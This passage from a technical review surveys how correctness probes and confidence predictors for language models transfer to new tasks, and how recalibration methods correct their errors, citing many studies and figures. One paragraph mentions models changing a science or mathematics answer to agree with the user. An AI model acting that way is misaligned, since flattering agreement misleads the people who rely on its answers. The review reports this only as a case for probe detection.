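The simplest change is in the target model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and a predictor gives a confidence of 0.8 to 400 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. 80% of those 500 answers are right, so the predictor is well calibrated at that confidence. On a harder task, the model gets only 400 of 1,000 right. If the predictor gives 0.8 to the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, it gives that confidence to about 229 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so only 53% of them are right. Calibration gets worse, but discrimination as measured by AUROC stays the same,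 because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The general predictor of Xiao and colleagues showed roughly this pattern when it moved from MMLU to TriviaQA. Anyone who knows the new accuracy can correct this kind of error.

A signal's relation to correctness can also change on the new task. For example, agreement among repeated answers suggests that an answer is correct on ordinary trivia questions, but not on questions about popular myths. Such a change worsens discrimination, and AUROC falls below 0.5 if the relation reverses. Calibration nearly always suffers too, because the confidence values still reflect the old relation.

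Finally, the predictor may have memorized which topics the model is good at. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for biology and 0.3 for law, and the new task is about music. It has no basis for ranking the answers about music, so discrimination drops towards 0.5. Calibration then depends on whether the predictor's confidence in unfamiliar topics happens to match the model's accuracy on music.

These failures can occur together, so a low score on a new task doesn't show which of them caused it. This applies to the low scores for rated demands on held-out benchmarks.

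### Ten models predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) designed their main test so that accuracy changed very little. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical collection MedMCQA, and a program that generates arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had four-option and ten-option versions, which made five datasets.

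The researchers assigned each topic entirely to training or entirely to testing. The test topics were computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin for medicine. For arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a single digit. The researchers tried 10,000 random divisions of each dataset and chose one that put about 90% of the questions in training and kept each model's accuracy similar on the training and test questions. The average difference in accuracy was 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

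The models answered without written reasoning, so Yax and colleagues could calculate everything from the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ of the $M$ options. If option $k$ is correct, accuracy and output consistency on a question are

$$\mathrm{Acc}=p_k,\qquad \mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

Accuracy here is the probability the model gives the right option, rather than a score of 0 or 1. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option that is, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

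For each model, the researchers trained LoRA adapters and a linear probe on the final activations together, with the goal of matching the model's accuracy on each question. They did this five times per dataset, for a total of 250 predictors.

Before training, the percentages that the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. This comparison favors training, because the first figure comes from stated confidence and the second from a probe. A stricter baseline would be output consistency itself, which anyone with the option probabilities can calculate without training. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, since halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged.

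### Near and far from the training data

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. A plot of its confidence against its accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high where accuracy is close to 1, but also on many questions where accuracy is close to 0 because the model reliably picks the same wrong option. On four-option arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

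To find out why arithmetic differed, Yax and colleagues tested the predictors from each of the five datasets on the test topics of all five. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means that confidence follows accuracy more closely than it follows consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
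| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The positive result on arithmetic is probably due to the test topic's close resemblance to the training topics, which include single-digit addition and harder multiplication. The MMLU-Pro training set has no subject that similar to philosophy. Arithmetic questions aren't special in themselves, because predictors trained on the other subjects follow consistency on them too.

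The researchers then measured distance question by question. They converted each question into an embedding and averaged its distance to the 100 nearest training questions. For each question they also calculated

$$\Delta e=|\mathrm{Acc}-c|-|\mathrm{Con}-c|$$

where $c$ is the trained confidence. A negative value means that confidence is closer to accuracy, and a positive one that it is closer to consistency. All three quantities were averages over the ten models and five training runs. $\Delta e$ rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.49.

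A correlation of 0.49 means that distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of this correlation may come from the contrast between arithmetic and everything else, since 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions were arithmetic. The result supports a gradual shift from accuracy to consistency, but distance in an embedding is a rough guide to where the shift happens.

The order of learning supports the same conclusion. Early in training, the probe's confidence followed consistency. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, it later followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but never did so on the test topics. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency, so the probe wasn't simply copying the option probabilities from the final layer. But the close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, and the average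 correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

### First-person and third-person signals

Yax and colleagues call consistency a first-person signal because the model can get it from its own internal state for any question. The other signal is how well the model does on certain topics, which it learns from its past results. They call this signal third-person because an outside observer could learn it the same way.

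This suggests that both sides of the dispute about self-knowledge are partly right. Predictions rely mostly on a record near the training data and on an internal signal further away. But that signal reflects how firmly the model prefers an answer, not whether the answer is right. An outsider can also measure it by sampling the model repeatedly, though the model can provide it before answering, with little compute.

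A predictor that relies on consistency can be overconfident on a new task because it can't distinguish a model's consistent errors from its right answers. Suppose a model strongly prefers one option on 100 questions in a familiar subject and is right on 90 of them. The predictor learns to output 0.9. If the model is right on only 60 of 100 such questions in a new subject, the predictor is overconfident by 0.3. Near its training data, the predictor can use the record of the model's failures on similar questions, but it has no such record for a new task. Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors make up a greater share of the mistakes of larger models, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

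The experiment covers small models, compressed to four bits per weight, that answer multiple-choice questions immediately. A model that reasons at length may correct a wrong first choice, and a predictor that runs after the answer could use that correction. Yax and colleagues tested neither long reasoning nor prediction after the answer.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) reached a similar conclusion with predictors applied after the model answers. Lu had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its answers were correct. The study focused on right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. Lu found a direction in the activations for one subject by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average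 for right ones, then used it to rank answers in the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones between 57% and 87% of the time.

Lu selected cases where the model misjudged its own answer, so these figures don't measure how often a predictor would fail on ordinary answers. They still show that a probe trained only on correctness labels can appear to transfer well to a new subject while mostly detecting whether the model endorses its answer.

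### Probes that fail on other tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested how well probes transfer between ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. They first found that a probe works best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On familiar questions, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics with a version of Mistral 7B.

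Most scores on other datasets were above 0.5, as we would expect if the probes detected a general truth signal. But the probes rarely did better than a simple measure based on the answer's lowest-scoring token, which needs no training. The scoring was also generous. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal, but someone using the probe on a new task wouldn't know to reverse it. Clear transfer occurred mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another.

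In the same work, a probe also helped with consistent errors, but only on familiar tasks. When the model answered a question 30 times, the probe could often pick out a right answer even if most of the 30 were wrong, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some types of question. In a separate test, probes had to identify the type of error-prone question. They recognized questions that produced many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but questions the model consistently answered wrong with only 0.59 to 0.67. As in the experiment by Yax and colleagues, variation in a model's answers was much easier to detect than a consistent error.

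*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) explains failed transfer by comparing the directions that linear probes use. Most pairs of tasks had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and transfer succeeded only where the directions were aligned. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an extreme case. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, another test of false answers. A probe fitted to HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so HaluEval had a usable signal, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA.

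Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, provides the clearest comparison of small and large changes of task. The aim was to match the quality of a probe that works after the answer without having to generate the answer. Kale trained a linear probe on the activations after the answer, then trained a second linear model to predict that probe's confidence from the question's activations alone. Kale tested this on five open models and nine datasets of factual recall, logic and mathematics. The table gives ECE with 500 training examples, and its first two rows are averages calculated from the five models' results.

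| Tested on | Trained directly on marks | Trained on the later probe's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Another dataset in the same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Another domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Within a domain, the method helped modestly and improved with more training data. Across domains, neither predictor improved steadily with more data, and neither was consistently better. Differences in accuracy between domains can't explain errors this large. Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of any dataset, so always outputting 0.5 would give an ECE of at most 0.15. The predictors must have given very high or very low confidence to many answers with little justification. Kale reports only ECE for this test, so the predictors' ranking of answers may have worsened less than their calibration.

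### The case for a general correctness signal

A study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 came to a much more optimistic conclusion. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a small neural network to correct the probabilities that a model gives to the options of a question. For each option $j$, the model processes the question together with that option, and the network predicts from the activations how far the option's probability $p_j$ is from the truth:

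$$r_j=y_j-p_j$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the right option has a probability of 0.3, its correction should be +0.7. The method centres the predicted corrections so that they sum to zero, adds them to the probabilities, and rescales the result. Miao and colleagues call this steering, although it changes the final probabilities rather than the activations.

They trained the network on commonsense and reading comprehension questions, then applied it to four other benchmarks without further training. The table shows averages for the three 7-billion-parameter models, calculated from their results.

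| Tested on | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 49.4% → 63.8% | 0.154 → 0.098 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.1% → 70.6% | 0.065 → 0.044 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.4% → 81.9% | 0.303 → 0.083 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 47.2% → 49.1% | 0.128 → 0.043 |

Miao and colleagues summarize this as a 14% gain in accuracy and a 49% reduction in ECE, and infer that the network has learned a general-purpose representation of correctness. The 14% is a relative gain, equal to about 7.6 percentage points. Most of it comes from the two science benchmarks, which resemble the common-sense questions in the training data. Their conference slides show Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematics rising from 27.4% to 45.7%, but in the paper the uncorrected model scores 44.9%, so the gain was less than one point. The slides'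 27.4% is close to the score of a rival steering method.

Calibration does improve, including on mathematics. But every task was multiple choice, and the network always compared options from the dataset, which is easier than judging a model's own answer. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is weaker when the reasoning differs, and that the direction may be "not fully task-agnostic".

Other evidence for a shared signal comes mostly from factual questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to keep probes from memorizing topics or relying on features such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained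 the probe to detect whether the added word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with both words, so the probe could not infer the label from the question and answer alone or from the added word alone.

These probes were trained on TriviaQA with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and tested on two other sets of factual questions. Their average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong marks, and they did better in five of the six combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models. We would expect this pattern if the ordinary probes had partly learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of probe read different tokens and their AUROC scores measure slightly different tasks.

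### Does the distance between tasks explain the disagreement?

A good part of the variation in results comes from how similar the new task is to the training tasks. Orgad and colleagues found transfer between tasks that require similar skills, Kale's predictors failed only when the domain changed, and CORAL raised accuracy most on questions like those in its training data. The studies also define success differently. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 on a new task has transferred if it only needs to beat chance, but not if it needs to beat token probabilities that reach 0.70 on their own.

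Two tasks can share a subject and still require different signals. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds, including empirical facts, logic and ethics. The probes transferred well between these kinds, but they mostly failed to detect when a model had changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with the user (AUROC of about 0.55). Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on several datasets also improved transfer, by 23 to 42 points in the three models with reported figures. A direction that works across tasks can therefore exist even if a probe trained on one task doesn't find it.

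Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly which probes would transfer ($R^2=0.98$). For two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, they calculated

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations on the new task. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that task, so it is not surprising that a probe transfers well when its scores agree with those of a probe fitted there. The calculation also requires the second probe, and therefore graded answers from the new task. The embedding distance of Yax and colleagues needs no graded answers, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

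## How can predictions be recalibrated for a new task?

Recalibration replaces each raw score $s$ with a probability $g(s)$ without changing the predictor. Fitting $g$ is easy with plenty of graded examples from the new task. With few or none, it requires an assumption about how the new task resembles the old ones.

### Four kinds of map

Temperature scaling fits a single number, $T$. If the score already estimates the probability of being correct, the method divides its log-odds by $T$:

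$$g_T(s)=\sigma\!\left(\frac1T\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every score toward 0.5. With $T=2$, for example, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). No temperature can move a score across 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a predictor that outputs 0.8 for answers that are right 40% of the time.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

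$$g_{a,b}(s)=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right)$$

The shift $b$ raises or lowers all the scores together, so they can cross 0.5. The method assumes the true log-odds are a linear function of the predictor's log-odds.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the graded answers by score and averages the marks of neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, have the marks 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means correct. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and outputs probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve, but each step needs enough examples to estimate its height reliably, and here the top step gives a probability of 1 based on only two answers.

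A spline joins several low-degree polynomials into one smooth curve. It can follow bends that Platt scaling can't, without the jumps of isotonic regression. It assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with the score, and each additional piece needs more data. It can also dip and reverse the order of some answers unless it is constrained to rise.

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it fits a step function, and answers on the same step get the same predicted probability, which creates ties.

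All these maps can work well on the dataset that supplied the graded examples. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) applied isotonic regression to a model's stated confidence on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known facts, and reduced its ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on mathematics problems. On GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, Llama 3.1 8B was right 35% of the time, but the average probability of its answer tokens was close to 1, giving an ECE of 0.622. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.091, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.064.

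### Correcting for a change in accuracy

Sometimes the only thing that changes is how often the target model is right. Let $\pi$ be its accuracy on the old task and $\pi'$ its accuracy on the new one. A calibrated confidence $p$ from the old task then becomes $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the predictor was trained on a task where accuracy was 80%, and accuracy on the new task is 50%. The odds of a correct answer were 4 on the old task and are 1 on the new one, so we multiply the odds of each prediction by 1/4. A confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.5, the new average, because 0.8 was only the old average and gave no information about the particular answer. A confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.83, which is still above average because the predictor had rated that answer as more likely than most to be correct.

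The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an answer is right equal the task's accuracy, expressed as odds, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often right answers get a given score than wrong ones do. The correction assumes that this ratio is the same on the new task. If wrong answers get higher scores on the new task than on the old one, the corrected confidence will still be too high.

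The correction adds a constant on the log-odds scale, so Platt maps fitted to two tasks should have the same slope $a$ and differ only in the shift $b$. The P(True) maps that Ma and colleagues fitted for Llama 3.1 8B come close to this. The slope is 0.53 on GSM8K and 0.57 on GSMHard, and the shift falls by 2.22, from 0.48 to −1.74. The model's accuracy is 82.4% on GSM8K and 35.0% on GSMHard, so the formula predicts a fall of 2.16. The prediction is also close for Llama 3.2 3B (2.29 predicted, 2.43 actual) and Qwen3-4B (1.86 predicted, 1.88 actual), though their slopes differ more between the two sets. It is too small for the two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B (1.68 predicted, 2.92 actual) and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 (1.37 predicted, 1.75 actual). The correction seems to be a good first guess between two sets of similar mathematics problems, but it can substantially underestimate the change.

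### What can a few graded answers settle?

The correction needs the accuracy on the new task, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With $n$ graded answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi'(1-\pi')}{n}}$$

With 50 graded answers and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 7 percentage points. In the example above, a prediction of 0.8 that should be corrected to 0.5 could easily be corrected to 0.43 or 0.57 instead. Halving the standard error takes 200 graded answers.

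Estimating the shape of a calibration curve takes far more data than estimating its overall level. If 50 answers are split evenly into five bins, the accuracy in each bin can have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Fifty answers can therefore show that a predictor is badly overconfident and roughly by how much, but not whether a prediction of 0.7 needs a different correction from a prediction of 0.8. Several hundred answers, about as many as Xiao and colleagues used to recalibrate their general predictor on TriviaQA, provide some basis for fitting a more flexible map.

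Ma and colleagues nevertheless found that isotonic regression often worked with only 50 examples. The raw scores were so poorly calibrated that even a crude curve was a large improvement. Hard datasets needed fewer examples than easy ones, because an easy dataset provides few errors to learn from. For example, Qwen3-4B answers 94% of GSM8K questions correctly, so a random sample of 50 answers contains about three mistakes. Ma and colleagues suggest sampling wrong answers more heavily. This would lower the sample's accuracy, so one would then have to apply the odds correction to reverse the effect.

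### Do fitted maps carry over?

Ma and colleagues also applied maps fitted on one dataset to the other without changing them. The table gives the ECE of the answer-token probabilities.

| Fitted on → used on | No map | Temperature | Isotonic | Isotonic, fitted on the target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → GSMHard (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| GSMHard → GSM8K (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.166 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
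| GSM8K → GSMHard (Qwen3-4B) | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| GSMHard → GSM8K (Qwen3-4B) | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

A map fitted on the easier dataset lowers confidence on the harder one, but not nearly enough. In three of the four cases, a map fitted on the harder dataset lowers confidence too much on the easier one and leaves calibration worse than it was without the map.

Moving a map between models can be even worse. Applying Qwen's GSM8K temperature of 3.9 to Llama on the same dataset raised the ECE from 0.166 to 0.824. The new ECE equals Llama's accuracy, so its confidence must have fallen almost to zero. This is probably because the temperature acts on the whole vocabulary, so a high value spreads the probability over many thousands of tokens.

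Afrin and Shihab (2026) ran a broader test in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Eight small language models judged answers from eight tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization and reading comprehension, and gave the probability that each answer was correct. For every judge and every ordered pair of tasks (448 cases), Afrin and Shihab fitted a recalibration map on 24 graded answers from the first task and tested it on 24 from the second. They counted a case as harmed if the Brier score was worse with the map than with the judge's raw probabilities.

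| Map | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | ECE | Cases harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.393 | |
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |
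| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |

Sixteen graded answers from the new task helped more than 24 from another task. But these judges were poor, with an average AUROC of 0.61 and a raw Brier score of 0.414. The best recalibration map in the table lowers the Brier score to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Temperature scaling probably did well mainly because it pulled extreme scores toward 0.5. Platt scaling also carries over a shift that reflects the old task's accuracy, which would explain why it did more harm.

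A calibration map fitted on other tasks can do more harm to a better judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232 (lower is better). On average, Platt maps fitted on other tasks raised it by 0.052, while maps fitted on 16 answers from the new task lowered it by the same amount and never made it worse.

The gap between the target model's accuracy on the two tasks is a poor guide to when Platt scaling will do harm. The correlation between the gap and the harm was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring the gap also requires graded answers from the new task, which are more useful for fitting a recalibration map.

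### Errors that cancel between groups

A map fitted on the right mixture of questions can still be miscalibrated for every part of that mixture. Suppose a predictor gives 0.7 to every answer, and half the questions are about history and half about mathematics. If the model is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of the mathematics questions, the overall ECE is 0, but the predictor's confidence is 0.2 too low for history and 0.2 too high for mathematics. It is therefore overconfident for a user who asks only about mathematics.

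In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) found that LLaMA-65B's overall expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU was lower than its ECE in most of the 57 subjects. Small samples somewhat inflate the ECE for individual subjects, but the same pattern appeared in a larger dataset.

Multicalibration requires calibration inside each of many groups, which may overlap. For every group $G$ and every confidence value $v$ that the predictor gives, the condition is

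$$P(\text{right}\mid p=v,\;x\in G)\approx v$$

A question about medical regulations can belong to both medicine and law, so one can't simply fit a separate map for each group. The usual algorithm corrects one error at a time. It finds the combination of group and confidence value with the largest error, measured as the squared gap between confidence and accuracy multiplied by the share of answers affected. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until all the remaining errors are small.

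The choice of groups determines which errors the algorithm can find. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, started from Qwen3-8B's P(True) and first used groups based on topic. For the 87 computer security answers with a confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence of 76.1% was then close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But the model was right only 50.0% of the time when its written reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the time otherwise. The average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

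They therefore added groups based on the reasoning. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each reasoning text, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier claim or checks a step independently. On new questions from the same benchmark, these groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with topic groups alone. Multicalibration can change how answers are ranked, unlike a single increasing map, because two answers with the same raw score can receive different corrections.

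Fedorova and colleagues then applied each predictor to benchmarks it was not fitted on. The table gives Brier scores for five of the twelve combinations. The last column gives the score for always outputting the model's accuracy on the new benchmark, calculated from that accuracy.

| Fitted on → used on | Raw P(True) | One map for all answers | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
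| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.186 |
| MMLU → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.236 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.166 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.166 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.139 |

Reasoning groups carried over better than topic groups in all twelve combinations, and usually better than both kinds of group together. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics from one benchmark may describe another benchmark's questions poorly, while expressions of uncertainty can be recognized in any benchmark. Rated demands had a similar advantage over text embeddings.

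Predictors with reasoning groups beat the constant in eight of the twelve combinations. The four failures all paired PopQA, where the model is right 21% of the time, with one of the two exam benchmarks, where it is right 75% to 83% of the time. Correcting the odds using a small graded sample might recover part of that loss.

### Recalibrating without graded answers

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task using only unlabelled questions, unless it assumes something about the task. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple case. Suppose all the answers on the new task look the same to the predictor. The unlabelled data then can't show whether the model is right 25% or 75% of the time, so any confidence the method outputs will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

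One option is to keep the odds correction and estimate the new accuracy from the scores. The method corrects the scores using its current estimate of accuracy, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats. In a simulation where only accuracy changed, this lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true accuracy lowered it to 0.173. The method made predictions worse in 49% of the 448 real transfers. Afrin and Shihab conclude that real tasks differ in more than accuracy. Small samples may also have contributed, because the real test used 24 graded answers and 16 unlabelled ones, while the simulation used 200 and 2,000.

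Thermometer assumes instead that a model's activations reveal how overconfident it is. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network $\psi$ on many tasks with graded answers. It reads the target model's activations $\phi(x)$ for a question and outputs a temperature. For a new task, one averages its output over $N$ unlabelled questions:

$$T=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi\bigl(\phi(x_i)\bigr)$$

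Thermometer reduced the average ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.260 to 0.078 when tested on each of the 57 MMLU subjects after training on the other 56. A single temperature fitted to the other subjects gave 0.119, and one fitted to all the graded answers from the new subject gave 0.062. Thermometer was better than a temperature fitted to graded answers from the new subject when there were fewer than about 30 of them. On the more varied tasks of BIG-bench, it was no better than a single temperature fitted to the other tasks, within the margin of error. The relation between activations and overconfidence may therefore hold mainly among similar tasks.

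Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the precision curve from 20 unlabelled questions. This curve gives the accuracy of the answers above each confidence threshold. They trained the model on 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology, and penalized overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. On new mixtures of MMLU subjects, the method reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.053 for Google's PaLM 2 Large and from 0.109 to 0.074 for LLaMA-65B. The subjects themselves were not new, so this is an easier test than Thermometer's.

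Fitting a temperature to the same 20 questions and their grades raised PaLM 2's ECE to 0.079, but 16 grades clearly helped Afrin and Shihab's judges. The difference is probably due to how well calibrated the models were to begin with. The judges had an ECE of 0.393, so even a noisy estimate improved their calibration a lot, while PaLM 2's calibration errors were smaller than the noise in the fit.

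More recent methods use a base model as the reference, since base models are often better calibrated than the chat models made from them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) chooses the temperature that brings the chat model's confidence closest to the base model's. It uses only questions where the two models agree, because otherwise the base model's confidence is about a different answer. The reference can come from another developer. Using Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

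Two later versions try to improve on this. *DiCal* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, compared with 0.078 for the earlier method and 0.108 without recalibration. *SupportCal* (2026) found that including some of the questions on which the models disagree can improve calibration, but the benefit shrinks as those questions approach full weight. It therefore weights each of these questions by how strongly the base model and other references support the chat model's answer.

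*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows when a reference can guarantee an improvement in another predictor. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.1 for half of all cases and 0.7 for the other half, an average of 0.4, while a calibrated reference always outputs 0.5. Because the reference is calibrated, the predictor's average must be too low. The smallest correction that makes the averages match raises its outputs to 0.2 and 0.8, which lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the individual outcomes are. If both sets of predictions could be calibrated, the method can't guarantee an improvement. In tests with three families of 8-billion-parameter models, it cut ECE by more than 40% on common benchmarks.

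The guarantee depends on the reference being calibrated, or nearly calibrated, on the new task, and only graded answers can confirm that. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are not reliably calibrated when they reason step by step, which is how people now use most strong models. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) says the main risk of its results is that people will trust label-free recalibration too much. Those results cover only one model family and only multiple-choice questions.

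### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some users need only a confidence threshold above which at most, say, 10% of answers are wrong, rather than a probability for every answer. They can read this threshold off the precision curve that Li and colleagues predict. For PaLM 2 on MMLU, thresholds chosen this way achieved 90% accuracy in 85% of the test mixtures, compared with 64% for thresholds from a single curve for all subjects and 47% for thresholds chosen from 20 graded answers.

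Conformal methods turn this into a guarantee by allowing for chance. One version starts with a list of thresholds, fixed in advance, and tests the strictest first. Suppose $m$ graded answers are above the threshold and $k$ of them are wrong. If the true error rate were $\alpha$, the probability of seeing so few errors would be

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}$$

A threshold passes if the probability of seeing so few errors among its accepted answers would be at most 5% when the true error rate is $\alpha$. One tests thresholds from highest to lowest, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last one that passed. With a probability of at least 95%, the true error rate among accepted answers is then at most $\alpha$. For a limit of 10%, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted answers to pass with no errors and 46 to pass with one, so 20 graded answers are too few even if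 all of them are correct.

The scores don't have to be calibrated. If they rank the answers badly, few or no thresholds will pass, so the user gets fewer answers, but the guarantee still holds. But the method requires the graded answers and the future ones to come from the same source, as if someone had shuffled them together and graded a random part.

A new task breaks that condition. Suppose 5% of the accepted answers are wrong on a task where the model's overall accuracy is 80%. If accuracy drops to 50% and nothing else changes, the odds that an accepted answer is right fall from 19 to 4.75, and 17% of the accepted answers are wrong. If wrong answers also get higher scores than before, the error rate can rise much further. Grading more answers from the old task tightens the bound for that task only. The bound can also fail for a single subject, since an overall error rate of 10% could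 mean 2% in history and 18% in mathematics.

In principle, giving more weight to old answers whose questions resemble the new ones can restore the guarantee. This works only if the two tasks overlap and similar questions are equally likely to be answered correctly in both. Afrin and Shihab used such weights for Platt scaling, but the weights made no difference because hardly any old questions resembled the new ones. A simple classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart almost perfectly. When tasks differ this much, getting a new bound requires grading answers from the new task.

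## Can past errors be used to anticipate recurring mistakes?

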